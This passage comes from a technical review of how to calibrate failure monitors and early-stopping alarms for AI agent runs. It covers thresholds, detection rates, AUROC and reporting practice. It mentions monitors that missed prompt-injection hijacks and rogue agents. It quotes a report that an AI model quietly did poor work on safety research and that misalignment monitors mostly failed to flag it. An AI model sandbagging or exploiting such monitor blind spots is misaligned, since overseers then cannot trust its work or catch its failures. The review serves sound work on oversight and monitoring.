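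Kotte also calculates the minimum share of runs a system has to flag. Suppose an agent fails on 40% of its runs and the operator wants at most 10% of unflagged runs to fail. Even a perfect monitor, which flags only failing runs, has to flag a third of all runs. The remaining failures are then 6.7% of all runs, or a tenth of the 66.7% not flagged. In general, if a share μ of runs fail and the limit is ε, the monitor has to flag at least (μ − ε)/(1 − ε) of all runs.

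An imperfect monitor has to flag more. Kotte tested 716 combinations across six language models and eight datasets, and the best of three calibration methods could certify only 80 of them at strict limits. Many of the other combinations had error rates far above the limit before any outputs were withheld.

#### How often an alarm is right

An operator may also want to know how often an alarm points to a real failure. A limit on false alarms alone gives no minimum for this, because the alarm might not catch any failures. Podolinsky and colleagues show that limits on both errors do give one. If a share π of runs fail, at least

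π(1 − β) / [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

of alarms are right. With 10% of runs failing, 5% false alarms and 43% misses, this comes to 56%, as in the table. At 1% failing, the minimum drops to 10%. In Podolinsky and colleagues' experiments, where failures were common, it ranged from 58% to 71%.

### Failures that the promise doesn't cover

A limit on misses applies only to failures like those in the calibration set. Suppose an alarm misses 5% of failures of known kinds, and then a new kind appears that the monitor can't detect. If the new kind makes up 20% of all failures, the overall missed-failure rate rises to 24%.

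A type of failure can also be missing from the calibration set by chance. If it makes up 1% of failures, a set of 99 failing runs has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. More examples wouldn't necessarily help, because an alarm that misses every failure of this type can still meet an overall 5% limit on missed failures.

Podolinsky and colleagues tested their thresholds on tasks that appeared in neither training nor calibration. The target for early detection held in every accepted case on familiar tasks, but in 57% to 90% of cases on the new ones.

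#### Failures labelled as successes

Calibration also depends on recognising each failure. Suppose a test suite catches 80% of an agent's faulty repairs, and the operator uses its results as labels to calibrate the alarm to catch 95% of failures. The 95% then applies only to the faults that the test suite finds. If the alarm catches only 30% of the others, its true detection rate is 82%, and it misses 18% of failures instead of 5%. This is plausible, since a fault subtle enough to pass the tests may also be hard for the monitor to detect.

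Mislabelled failures cause a different problem when the operator limits false alarms. Suppose 99 calibration runs are labelled "success", but the five highest-scoring ones are undetected failures. A 5% limit puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which is above the scores of all the runs that really succeeded. The alarm will then rarely go off on successful runs, but it will also miss failures that a correct threshold would have caught.

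The labels in these experiments also have limits. Schirmer and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each final answer with the reference answer, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counted as a success. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to estimate, from a video of each failed attempt, when the failure became apparent, so their early-detection targets depend on those estimates.

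In Feng and colleagues' phone benchmark, annotators had to judge whether an action was harmful using only what was visible at that step. This keeps later information out of the labels, but annotators can label an action as harmless if its harm becomes clear only later.

Some failures leave few signs for either a monitor or a labeller. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI as reporting in November 2026 that its misalignment monitors had not flagged most of the sessions in which staff noticed its GPT-6 Astra model quietly doing poor work on safety research.

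#### Severe failures among mild ones

The missed-failure rate gives every failure the same weight. If 97 of an agent's 100 failures are formatting errors and three are deletions of customer data, an alarm can miss all three deletions and still meet a 5% limit.

The operator can set a separate limit for severe failures, much as Li and colleagues set a separate threshold for each finding. But even the average guarantee at 5% needs 19 severe failures. If 3% of failures are severe, collecting 19 takes about 630 failing runs, or about 6,300 runs in total for an agent that fails on 10% of its tasks.

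Giving severe failures a higher weight doesn't avoid this requirement. Suppose missing a severe failure counts as a loss of 1 and missing a mild one as 0.05. If 3% of failures are severe, ensuring that the alarm misses at most 5% of the severe ones requires limiting the average loss to 5% of 3%, or 0.15%. Conformal risk control needs at least 666 failing runs to support a limit that low, about as many as before. Operators could instead stage severe failures in a test environment, but the guarantee would cover real ones only if the monitor scored them like the staged ones.

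## Stopping unpromising runs early to save compute

An operator who stops runs to save compute has reason to worry more about false alarms than about missed failures. A missed failure uses only the tokens the run would have used anyway, whereas stopping a run that would have succeeded loses the user its result. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a target for success retention, the share of otherwise successful runs that pass every check. Retention equals one minus the false-alarm rate, so a 90% target allows a false-alarm rate of 10%.

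How much more a false alarm costs than a missed failure depends on the cost of finishing a run and the value of a success. Suppose finishing a run costs another $1 and a success is worth $20. Stopping a run that would have failed saves $1, while stopping one that would have succeeded loses a net $19. Stopping therefore saves money on average only if the run's chance of success is below 5%.

*BAGEN* (2026) describes the same asymmetry and tests a policy that stops a run when the agent's own model predicts that it can't finish the task. Across models, this saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

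A missed failure wastes only compute if the agent works in a sandbox and someone checks the result before using it. Training often meets these conditions. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) stopped unpromising practice runs during reinforcement learning, which cut training computation by up to 47.3% with comparable final performance.

The argument does not hold if the agent can send emails, make payments or delete files, because a failing run can then do damage that far exceeds the cost of its tokens. It also does not hold if someone relies on a wrong result that looks right. In these cases the operator needs a limit on missed failures, even if that means more false alarms. Stopping a run can also cause harm, for example by leaving a database migration half finished.

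### Six gates and one retention target

Ruan and colleagues' method, which they call a cascade, checks a run after each of its first six rounds. A round is one action and the response to it. At each check, or gate, a probe computes a failure score from the agent's internal activations at the end of its latest action. The gate stops the run if the score exceeds that gate's threshold.

Each gate has a retention budget, the minimum share of successful runs it must let through. The binomial calculation for high-probability guarantees sets the threshold so the gate meets this budget with 95% confidence.

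These budgets don't determine how many successful runs survive all the gates. Two gates that each keep 98% of successful runs may together keep only 96%, and six could keep anywhere from 88% to 98%, depending on how often they stop the same successful runs. Measuring that overlap requires replaying whole runs through all the gates.

A cautious operator could assume that no two gates would stop the same successful run, so their error rates add up. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, each of the six gates could then stop at most 1.67% of them. Establishing with 95% confidence that a gate meets this limit takes at least 179 successful calibration runs. Ruan and colleagues had about 160 calibration runs for each agent and environment, including failures, so no gate could have stopped a run under this rule.

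They searched for a good allocation instead. Each gate's budget could be 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% switches the gate off. Six options at six gates give 46,656 allocations. For each, they set the thresholds on the calibration runs, replayed the cascade on separate validation runs, and recorded its retention and token savings. They then chose the allocation with the largest savings among those whose validation retention was at least 2 percentage points above the target. If no allocation qualifies, the cascade doesn't stop any runs.

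The search can use the allowance for false alarms at the gates where it saves the most compute. Stopping a run at an early gate can save more of that run, but the probe may not have much evidence yet. At a later gate the probe has better evidence, but fewer runs are left to stop, since over a third of the runs in these experiments ended within two rounds.

### Certifying the cascade after the search

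A search over thousands of allocations tends to pick one that was lucky on the validation runs. Suppose 20 allocations each have a true retention of 89%, just short of a 90% target, and the validation set contains 100 successful runs. If an allocation must keep at least 92 of those runs to qualify, each has a 22% chance of qualifying. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one qualifies would be 99%. Real allocations are tested on the same runs and share many thresholds, so their results are correlated, but the search still favours lucky ones.

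Ruan and colleagues measured this effect with one of their agents over 20 random splits of the data. Retention on the test runs fell below the target in 6 to 12 of the 20 splits without the 2-point margin, depending on the target, and in 1 to 4 with it. The margin reduced token savings by about one point at a 90% target and about ten points at a 95% target.

To get a formal guarantee, the operator freezes the chosen cascade and replays it once on fresh successful runs. The search never used these runs to choose the cascade, so one binomial test is enough, however many allocations the search considered. With 200 fresh successful runs and a 90% retention target, the cascade passes if it stops at most 12 of them. A cascade whose true retention is 90% or less would pass with a probability of at most 3.2%. If the cascade fails and the operator chooses another, the second test needs new runs or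 a statistical correction.

This certificate is optional, and the savings Ruan and colleagues report rely on the 2-point margin instead. The test also assumes independent runs, but their data contain four or eight attempts at each task, so a certificate based on similar data would have to count tasks rather than attempts.

### What the cascade saved

Ruan and colleagues tested three small models in two environments. In TextCraft, the agent crafts an item by following recipes with several steps. In WebShop, it searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a request. They collected 800 runs for each of the six pairs of model and environment, and repeated the procedure on 20 random splits. The table shows the average share of generated tokens saved by the cascade and by the best single gate.

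| Environment and model | Cascade, 90% target | Single gate, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target | Single gate, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 8.0% |
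| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Average retention on the test runs stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the target. The savings varied much more, with a standard deviation across splits of 7 to 16 points at the 95% target.

As a baseline, refusing a random tenth of all tasks keeps 90% of successes and saves about 10% of tokens. Every cascade in the table beats this, but the weakest saves 24.7%, only about 15 points more.

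The cascade also saved more compute than six gates with equal budgets, which saved at most 8.3%. But Ruan and colleagues don't compare it with a single threshold on each run's highest score. Once scores from different rounds are on a common scale, this threshold controls retention across all six gates directly, without a search over allocations. Their results therefore show that using several gates helps, but not that the search is worth the extra data it needs.

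Access to the model's internals increased the savings. At the 95% target, the probe alone saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used only simple features of the agent's behaviour, such as error messages and the probabilities of its words. Adding those features to the probe did not save more tokens.

Ruan and colleagues ran a stress test on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with 477 runs for each of two models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which succeeded in 250 runs, the cascade saved 19.7% of tokens at a 90% retention target and 10.7% at a 95% target. Average retention was slightly below target in both cases, at 89.1% and 94.3%.

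Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 runs, and about a fifth of these (21) were used for calibration. A gate needs at least 19 successful runs to support an 85% budget and 29 to support a 90% budget, so most gates could do little or nothing. At the 90% target, the cascade saved 4.3% of tokens and lost 4.0% of successes, hardly better than refusing tasks at random. Ruan and colleagues present this as a safe way to fail, and it did protect most successes, but the operator would have gained almost nothing from the monitor.

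The savings also have to make up for the runs used to collect data. If an operator runs 800 tasks only to build the monitor and then saves 45% per run, the savings make up for those tasks after about 1,800 further runs. If the operator saves 13.6% per run, this takes about 5,900 runs. These figures leave out extracting activations and running the monitor, and Ruan and colleagues didn't measure savings in time or money.

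### EarlyEval and measured prediction errors

Developers who evaluate an agent on a benchmark often need only its score, so they can stop a run that is clearly going to succeed as well as one that is going to fail. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-step run in which the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23. The change was correct, and the remaining steps only tested it.

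EarlyEval uses two classifiers built from decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure. They learn from other agents' runs on the same benchmark, using features such as repeated actions, test results and the text of recent steps. The system stops a run when either classifier's probability reaches a threshold, and records the predicted outcome as the result.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, a threshold of 95% stopped about 35% of runs and predicted 95% of their outcomes correctly. It saved 26% of steps and changed an agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of steps but changed the success rate by 4.1 points.

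These are measured error rates and carry no formal guarantee for a new agent. Shi and colleagues rescaled the classifiers' outputs to behave like probabilities, but the thresholds still weren't reliable everywhere. At the 95% threshold, the success classifier was right 93.9% of the time on SWE-bench Verified. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, it was right only 65.6% of the time when the agent used software absent from the training data, although it stopped very few runs there.

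An average over agents can also hide large errors for one of them. On TerminalBench, early stopping lowered one agent's measured success rate by 4.6 points. Even a small drop in the success rate can mean losing a larger share of the successful runs. On Toolathlon, a tool-use benchmark, the failure classifier wrongly stopped about 0.9% of all runs at a 90% threshold. If a quarter of all runs would otherwise succeed, that is about 3.6% of the successful runs.

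In this setting, a wrong stop distorts a score rather than depriving a user of a result, and wrong predictions of success partly cancel out wrong predictions of failure. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for comparing versions during development, but advise running agents to completion for official scores.

### FailFast–RestartSmart and a second attempt

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents FailFast, a monitor for coding agents whose results people want to keep. FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reads the issue and the agent's eight latest steps. It learns to predict both the final outcome and how many of the tests the agent must fix would pass with the current edits. It can raise an alarm only after step 20, and only after several suspicious scores.

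At a target of 5% false alarms, FailFast caught between 23% and 35% of failures across four agents and saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens. Much of this saving came from run length. For the agent with the 20.4% saving, a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an adapted version of FailFast ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance, so it may mainly detect hard tasks.

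The 5% target isn't a guarantee either. Wang, Lyu and colleagues searched for the alarm rule that caught the most failures within the target, using the same held-out runs on which they report the results. They say a version that used separate runs for the search and the results performed almost identically. For the agent Qwen3.6-27B, the chosen rule wrongly stopped 16 of 333 successful runs, or 4.8%. A high-probability guarantee of 5% would allow at most 9 wrong stops, even for a rule with a single threshold, and fewer after accounting for the search and the five attempts at each task.

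RestartSmart, the second part of the system, gives the agent another attempt after an alarm, so the user can still get a result if the stop was a mistake. In the new attempt, the agent doesn't see the old conversation, but it can inspect the stopped run's code changes and apply them if they seem useful. The system lets the first run continue until its edits have settled, to avoid passing on a half-finished change.

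The effect is clearest for Qwen3.6-27B at a target of 25% false alarms. Without a monitor, 333 of its 500 runs succeeded. The alarm stopped 80 of those successful runs and 114 failing ones. These counts are calculated from the percentages that Wang, Lyu and colleagues report.

| After an alarm | Stopped successes still lost | Stopped failures recovered | Final successes out of 500 | Change in tokens |
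|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 80 | 0 | 253 | −49.0% |
| Restart from scratch | 22 | 23 | 334 | +18.2% |
| Restart with the earlier edits available | 7 | 33 | 359 | +43.8% |

When stopped runs get a second attempt, the alarm's retention rate alone is a poor guide to how many successes the user loses. The alarm kept 76% of successful runs, but after the stopped runs restarted with the earlier edits, the user lost only 2% of the original successes. With restarts, the system uses more tokens than an agent without a monitor, so it produces additional successes but doesn't save compute.

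### Stopping when the answer looks right or the search looks hopeless

Reasoning models can also waste tokens after finding the right answer. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) use two confidence thresholds to decide when to stop a model's reasoning. At regular points, they make the model produce an interim answer and measure its confidence. They stop the reasoning and have the model give that answer if confidence reaches the upper threshold, or stop because further work looks hopeless if confidence falls to or below the lower one.

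A fixed lower threshold would stop a model only if its confidence dropped. Wang, Suresh and colleagues therefore make the lower threshold rise as the model uses more tokens:

lower threshold = l + (u − l) / (1 + exp(−c(ω − sB))).

Here ω is the number of tokens used, B is the total token budget, l and u are the threshold's lowest and highest possible values, c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets when it rises. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 0.04 after 2,000 tokens and 0.45 after 5,000. A model whose confidence stays at 0.3 may therefore continue after 2,000 tokens but not after 5,000.

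Each threshold has its own error limit. The upper threshold's limit applies to wrong answers that the model gives because its confidence was high. The lower threshold's limit applies to the average loss from stopping problems that the model might still have solved. The loss for a stopped problem is the share of the current and remaining checks at which the answer would have been right. If ten checks remain, including the current one, and the answer would be right only at the last, stopping loses a correct final answer but adds a loss of only 0.1. If every stopped problem were like this, a 5% limit on the average loss would allow the system to stop half of all problems, even though the model would have solved each of them.

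To get a high-probability guarantee for each limit, Wang, Suresh and colleagues add a correction of √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the loss measured on n validation problems. With 50 problems and δ = 5%, the correction is 17 percentage points, so the method can't guarantee a limit below 17%, even for a threshold with no measured loss.

Two features of the method weaken this guarantee. It assumes that the true loss changes in only one direction as a threshold moves, and it chooses the upper threshold before adding the lower one. If the lower threshold then removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones, the error rate among the remaining answers rises. For example, suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. If the lower threshold removes 1 wrong answer and 45 of the 90 correct ones, 9 of the remaining 54 are wrong, and the error rate rises from 10% to 17%.

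The third weakness is that Wang, Suresh and colleagues search over many thresholds and several measures of confidence without correcting for the number of candidates, a problem that Ruan and colleagues' certificate solves. With 400 candidates, a simple correction would raise the 17 points to 30. The error rates nevertheless stayed consistently below the limits in their tests on mathematics problems, which used 50 validation problems in each of 40 random splits. The correction they do use is cautious for any single candidate, which may have compensated for the search.

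The savings from each threshold depend on the share of problems that are solvable. When three quarters were solvable within the token budget, the upper threshold produced most of the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many never reached the upper threshold and used the whole budget. Adding the lower threshold saved many of those tokens at similar accuracy.

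## How the monitor's ranking limits what can be detected

Calibration limits how many successful runs an alarm may flag, but how many failing runs it catches at that setting depends on how well the monitor ranks failing runs above successful ones. Schirmer and colleagues conclude from their experiments that an alarm can only be as good as the signal it relies on. Gao also notes that more calibration runs don't separate scores that overlap. If they are right, an operator who already has enough calibration runs and wants to catch more failures should improve the monitor.

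### What calibration can't change

Calibrating for 5% false alarms selects the point on the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is 5%, or a point further left if the guarantee is conservative. It doesn't change the curve.

Calibrating the scores to make them better probabilities doesn't help either if the conversion is strictly increasing, so that higher scores stay higher. Suppose an operator squares every score. A run exceeds 0.70 on the old scale exactly when it exceeds 0.49 on the new one, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.49 on the new scale flags the same runs as before. The same is true for every threshold and every strictly increasing function, so the ROC curve and the AUROC don't change.

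Other changes to the scores do alter the curve. Rounding gives different scores the same value, which removes points from the curve. A conversion that differs from step to step can change which of two runs has the higher maximum, and so can a rule that combines earlier scores, such as e-valuator. Such a rule may detect more, but the total variation limit still applies.

### From AUROC to a detection rate

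A simple model shows roughly what an AUROC means for detection. Suppose the highest scores of successful runs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failing runs follow the same distribution shifted up by d. The difference between a random failing score and a random successful one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If z is the threshold that a share α of successful runs exceed, the detection rate is Φ(d − z). For an AUROC of 0.90, d is 1.81. A 5% false-alarm rate requires z = 1.64, which gives a detection rate of Φ(0.17), or 57%.

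| AUROC | d | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 6% | 18% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 13% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 83% | 95% | 98% |

In this model, catching 80% of failures takes an AUROC of about 0.96 at a 5% limit and about 0.99 at a 1% limit.

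In this model, raising the monitor's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 improves detection about as much as going from 99 successful calibration runs to unlimited data. With 99 runs and the high-probability guarantee at α = δ = 5%, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 38% of failures on average. It catches about 52% with 1,000 runs and would catch 57% with unlimited data. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 57% with 99 runs.

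We can check the normal model against a published result. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) trained a detector that checks records of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control. The detector had an AUROC of 0.879, and its threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. At that detection rate, the normal model predicts a false-alarm rate of 21%. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, about 7.3% of alarms would be correct. Abbasi and colleagues measured 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every correct one.

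Real scores often depart from the model, mainly because the scores of failing and successful runs can have different spreads. If the scores of failing runs have twice the standard deviation of those of successful runs, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 detects 73% of failing runs at a 5% false alarm rate. If the scores of failing runs have half the standard deviation, a monitor with the same AUROC detects 34% at that false alarm rate.

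### When the monitor with the higher AUROC detects less

Suppose agents get stuck in a loop in 60% of failing runs. Monitor A scores all of these runs above every successful run, but it can't distinguish the other 40% of failing runs from successful ones. Its AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. Monitor B follows the normal model with an AUROC of 0.90.

| False-alarm rate | Detection, monitor A (AUROC 0.80) | Detection, monitor B (AUROC 0.90) |
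|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 30% |
| 5% | 62% | 57% |
| 10% | 64% | 70% |
| 20% | 68% | 83% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 7%. Monitor B has the higher AUROC because it catches more failures at higher false-alarm rates, where few operators would set an alarm. If the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, an operator who chose B for its AUROC would catch half as many failures as with the other monitor.

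A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no failing runs when the false alarm limit is low. If 6% of successful runs score above every failing run, and all failing runs score above the other 94%, the AUROC is 0.94. A threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% of successful runs then flags no failing runs. This could happen if the monitor gives its highest scores to unusual but harmless behavior, such as an agent deliberately running a failing test before fixing the bug.

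### High AUROCs in Gao's audit

Gao's audit, from October 2026, measured detection under the high-probability guarantee, with thresholds fixed before testing. Two of its four benchmarks contain single requests to a language model instead of agent runs. In one, the monitor classifies whether a message describes a high-stakes situation, and in the other, it predicts whether a small model will refuse a request. The monitors in the table combine the model's internal activations with features of the visible text.

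| Benchmark | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detection, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detection, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |

Gao required at least 80% detection at both settings, and neither monitor reached it. The monitors' ranking only partly explains this, because the false-alarm rates were well below the limits. The high-stakes benchmark had only 69 calibration examples, so the threshold for the 5% setting was the highest calibration score. A monitor that detects 64% of cases with a 0.7% false-alarm rate ranks cases better than the normal model predicts from its AUROC.

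The refusal benchmark gives clearer evidence that the monitor's scores limited detection. Gao also tried removing the threshold's correction for an unlucky calibration set there, using a monitor based on activations alone. At the 5% setting, this raised detection only from 72% to 75%. Most of the missed refusals therefore had scores too similar to those of other requests for better calibration to catch them.

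The AgentDojo result mentioned earlier is more striking but harder to interpret. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed an attacker at least once. The monitor read the agent's activations, averaged over the whole request, just after a tool result had delivered the attacker's instructions.

The sample is small, and Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance. But if the cases are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 0% to about 9%, so a larger sample would be unlikely to show that the monitor is useful.

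A bigger problem is that the AUROC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the detection rate counts cases with up to ten attempts each. The threshold also covers all the safe attempts in a case, so it is stricter than one for a single attempt. Gao's main monitors, which had an AUROC of about 0.80 when measured by case, caught one or two of the 38.

The choice of unit made a large difference. When Gao reanalysed the data with one attempt per case, the monitor that read only the visible text caught 5 of 14 cases at the 5% setting, but only 2 of 38 with ten attempts. The zero detections are a warning for systems that let an agent retry a task, but they don't show what a monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 would catch in single runs. At the 10% setting, the main monitors also exceeded their false-alarm limit, which suggests the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

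### Changing the score and keeping the alarm rule

If the score limits detection, replacing the score should improve detection even when the alarm rule stays the same. Schirmer and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on MATH problems. They compared their usual process reward model with the lowest probability Mistral gave to any token in the current step, a score that takes almost no extra compute.

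With a 30% limit on false alarms, the process reward model caught more than 90% of incorrect solutions and the token probabilities caught about 50%. Detection was lower with token probabilities under all four alarm rules tested, including both versions of e-valuator. In the normal model, these detection rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.90 and 0.64, and would fall to 56% and 13% with a 5% limit. However, using the process reward model means running a second model at every step.

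The gap in detection between FineHarm and the red-teaming conversations supports the same conclusion, but more weakly, because both the data and the monitors differed.

In Gao's audit, adding activations to the text monitor on the high-stakes benchmark raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but detection at the 5% setting rose from 38% to 64%. A small gain in AUROC can therefore accompany a large gain in detection at the alarm's threshold. The size of the detection gain is uncertain because each threshold came from the highest of 69 scores.

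*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares a small classifier built from decision trees with judge models at detecting false successes, which are runs where the agent claims to have finished a task that it failed. When each monitor flagged 10% of all runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%, hardly more than the 10% that random flagging would find. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes and that the classifier had a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The classifier was also more than 3,000 times faster than a call to a judge model.

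#### Ranking diagnoses by their chance of error

*Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) gives more mixed evidence from an agent that orders tests for patients with abdominal pain. At each stage, a score estimates the chance that the agent's current diagnosis is wrong. If the score is low enough, the system accepts the diagnosis. Otherwise it orders another test or hands the case over for review. The goal was to accept a diagnosis for at least 70% of patients, with at most 25% of accepted diagnoses being wrong.

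Wu and Rus compared several scores on the same diagnoses and sequence of tests. A small p-value in the table means that the calibration data strongly support both goals.

| Score | AUROC | Calibration p-value | Accepted diagnoses that were wrong | Patients given a diagnosis | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict errors | 0.853 | 0.005 | 17.5% | 80.9% | 0.87 |
| Agent's highest diagnosis probability | 0.715 | 0.504 | 18.5% | 78.2% | 0 |
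| Agent's own stopping score | 0.552 | 0.902 | 25.0% | 71.9% | 6.18 |

Only the trained score had strong support from the calibration data. The agent's own stopping score performed much worse, with more errors and about six tests per patient. But on the 367 patients used for evaluation, the simple probability score had almost the same error rate as the trained score and needed no tests. The trained score's higher AUROC therefore made the goals easier to certify without clearly improving the outcome. Wu and Rus treat all these results as exploratory because they had seen the calibration and evaluation labels while developing the method.

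### Detection and lead time

A high detection rate can be of little use if most alarms come at the end of the run. Huang and colleagues measured detection and timing separately for PrefixGuard, their trace classifier. It estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps, called the horizon. With an unlimited horizon, it estimates the chance that the run will fail at all.

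Huang and colleagues set each threshold with the rank argument, aiming for at most 10% false alarms. Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard caught 56.1% to 93.0% of failures, depending on the benchmark. An alarm at the last step didn't count. The lead is the share of the run remaining when the alarm goes off, averaged over all failing runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

| Benchmark | Detection, horizon of 3 steps | Lead, horizon of 3 steps | Detection, unlimited horizon | Lead, unlimited horizon |
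|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web browsing) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (conversations with tool use) | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (coding) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

On SkillsBench, the two horizons gave almost the same detection rate, but the unlimited horizon gave a lead about nine times as long. On τ²-Bench, the operator has to choose between catching nearly every failure late and catching 88% of them much earlier. Measured false-alarm rates in these eight settings ranged from 7.4% to 12.3%.

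The contrast is even sharper for Huang and colleagues' simple baseline method, which counts each type of action in the run so far and measures how far these counts depart from the pattern in successful runs. On three of the four benchmarks it caught every failing run, but with a lead of only 4% to 8%, or one or two steps in a 30-step run. Such alarms might help a reviewer checking finished work, but they would save almost no computation and would often come too late to prevent damage.

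Some of PrefixGuard's early detection may come from recognising hard tasks, because every task in the test set also appears in the training runs. Measuring the AUROC within each task would show how much.

These figures come from the version of the paper dated 25 September 2026. Some differ a lot from those in an earlier version, which reported its main results only for a three-step horizon. The earlier WebArena data contained 4,427 runs, of which 7.9% succeeded. The current data contain 6,047 runs, including some by two newer agents, and 22.4% of them succeeded. Detection on WebArena with a three-step horizon rose from 29% to 51%. On TerminalBench, where the data didn't change, it stayed at 96%.

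The earlier WebArena result also combines good ranking with poor detection. Huang and colleagues measure ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that come shortly before a failure, and recall is the share of steps shortly before a failure that the monitor flags. On WebArena this area was 0.900, the highest of the four benchmarks, yet the alarm caught only 29% of failing runs, and fewer than 1% before their last few steps. One reason for the mismatch is that the area depends on how common steps shortly before a failure are. They made up 36% of all steps in the earlier WebArena data, so random scores would have reached an area of 0.36. On the other three benchmarks, random scores would have reached less than 0.10.

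### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between false-alarm rates of 0 and some maximum r, which is the only part of the curve an operator would use. Researchers often divide this area by r to get the average detection rate over that range, as *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* does with r = 10%. A perfect monitor then gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets r/2, which is 0.05 for r = 10%.

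For the two monitors with crossing curves, partial AUROC up to a 10% false-alarm rate reverses the order given by the full AUROC. Monitor A scores 0.62 and monitor B scores 0.53, because A does better at strict limits. If the limit r is raised to 20%, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.65. An operator therefore has to choose r before comparing monitors, because the choice could determine which one scores higher. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* mentions this weakness and adds that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power. At low false-alarm rates, the curve depends on the few successful runs with the highest scores.

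On the refusal benchmark, Gao trained a monitor on partial AUROC, so that it would do well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC was lower than the original monitor's, 0.918 instead of 0.934. But at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, and its false-alarm rate was 6.7% instead of 8.7%. Anyone choosing between the two by AUROC would therefore have picked the original, which performed worse at this setting.

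Gao presents this result as exploratory because the test results were already known before the experiment. A separate version aimed at the 5% setting failed, lowering detection from 72% to 57%. Training for a narrow part of the curve leaves fewer examples to learn from, so it may not work reliably without much more data.

### What a report on a monitor should include

Published evaluations often leave out the figures an operator needs. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal cases, 16% to 86% of cases were abnormal, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure, such as AUROC, that doesn't depend on a single threshold.

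*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends reporting detection at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic axes so that its left end is visible. For agent runs, the 0.1% rate often can't be guaranteed, because a finite threshold at that limit needs at least 999 successful calibration runs with the average guarantee, and at least 2,995 with the high-probability guarantee at δ = 5%.

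*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, reports detection, false alarms and early intervention separately. A judge model and a system of fixed rules look similar on detection rate alone, catching 95% and 86% of rogue runs, but the judge had 5.6% false alarms and the rules had 78%. In the test set, 8.1% of runs were rogue, so about 60% of the judge's alarms were right, compared with 9% for the rules.

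For an alarm on agent runs, a useful report would give:

- the event the monitor predicts, and whether the results count single runs or several attempts at a task;
- the AUROC for that same unit, and a partial AUROC with its range fixed in advance;
- the detection rate at each false-alarm limit, along with the false-alarm rate measured on new runs;
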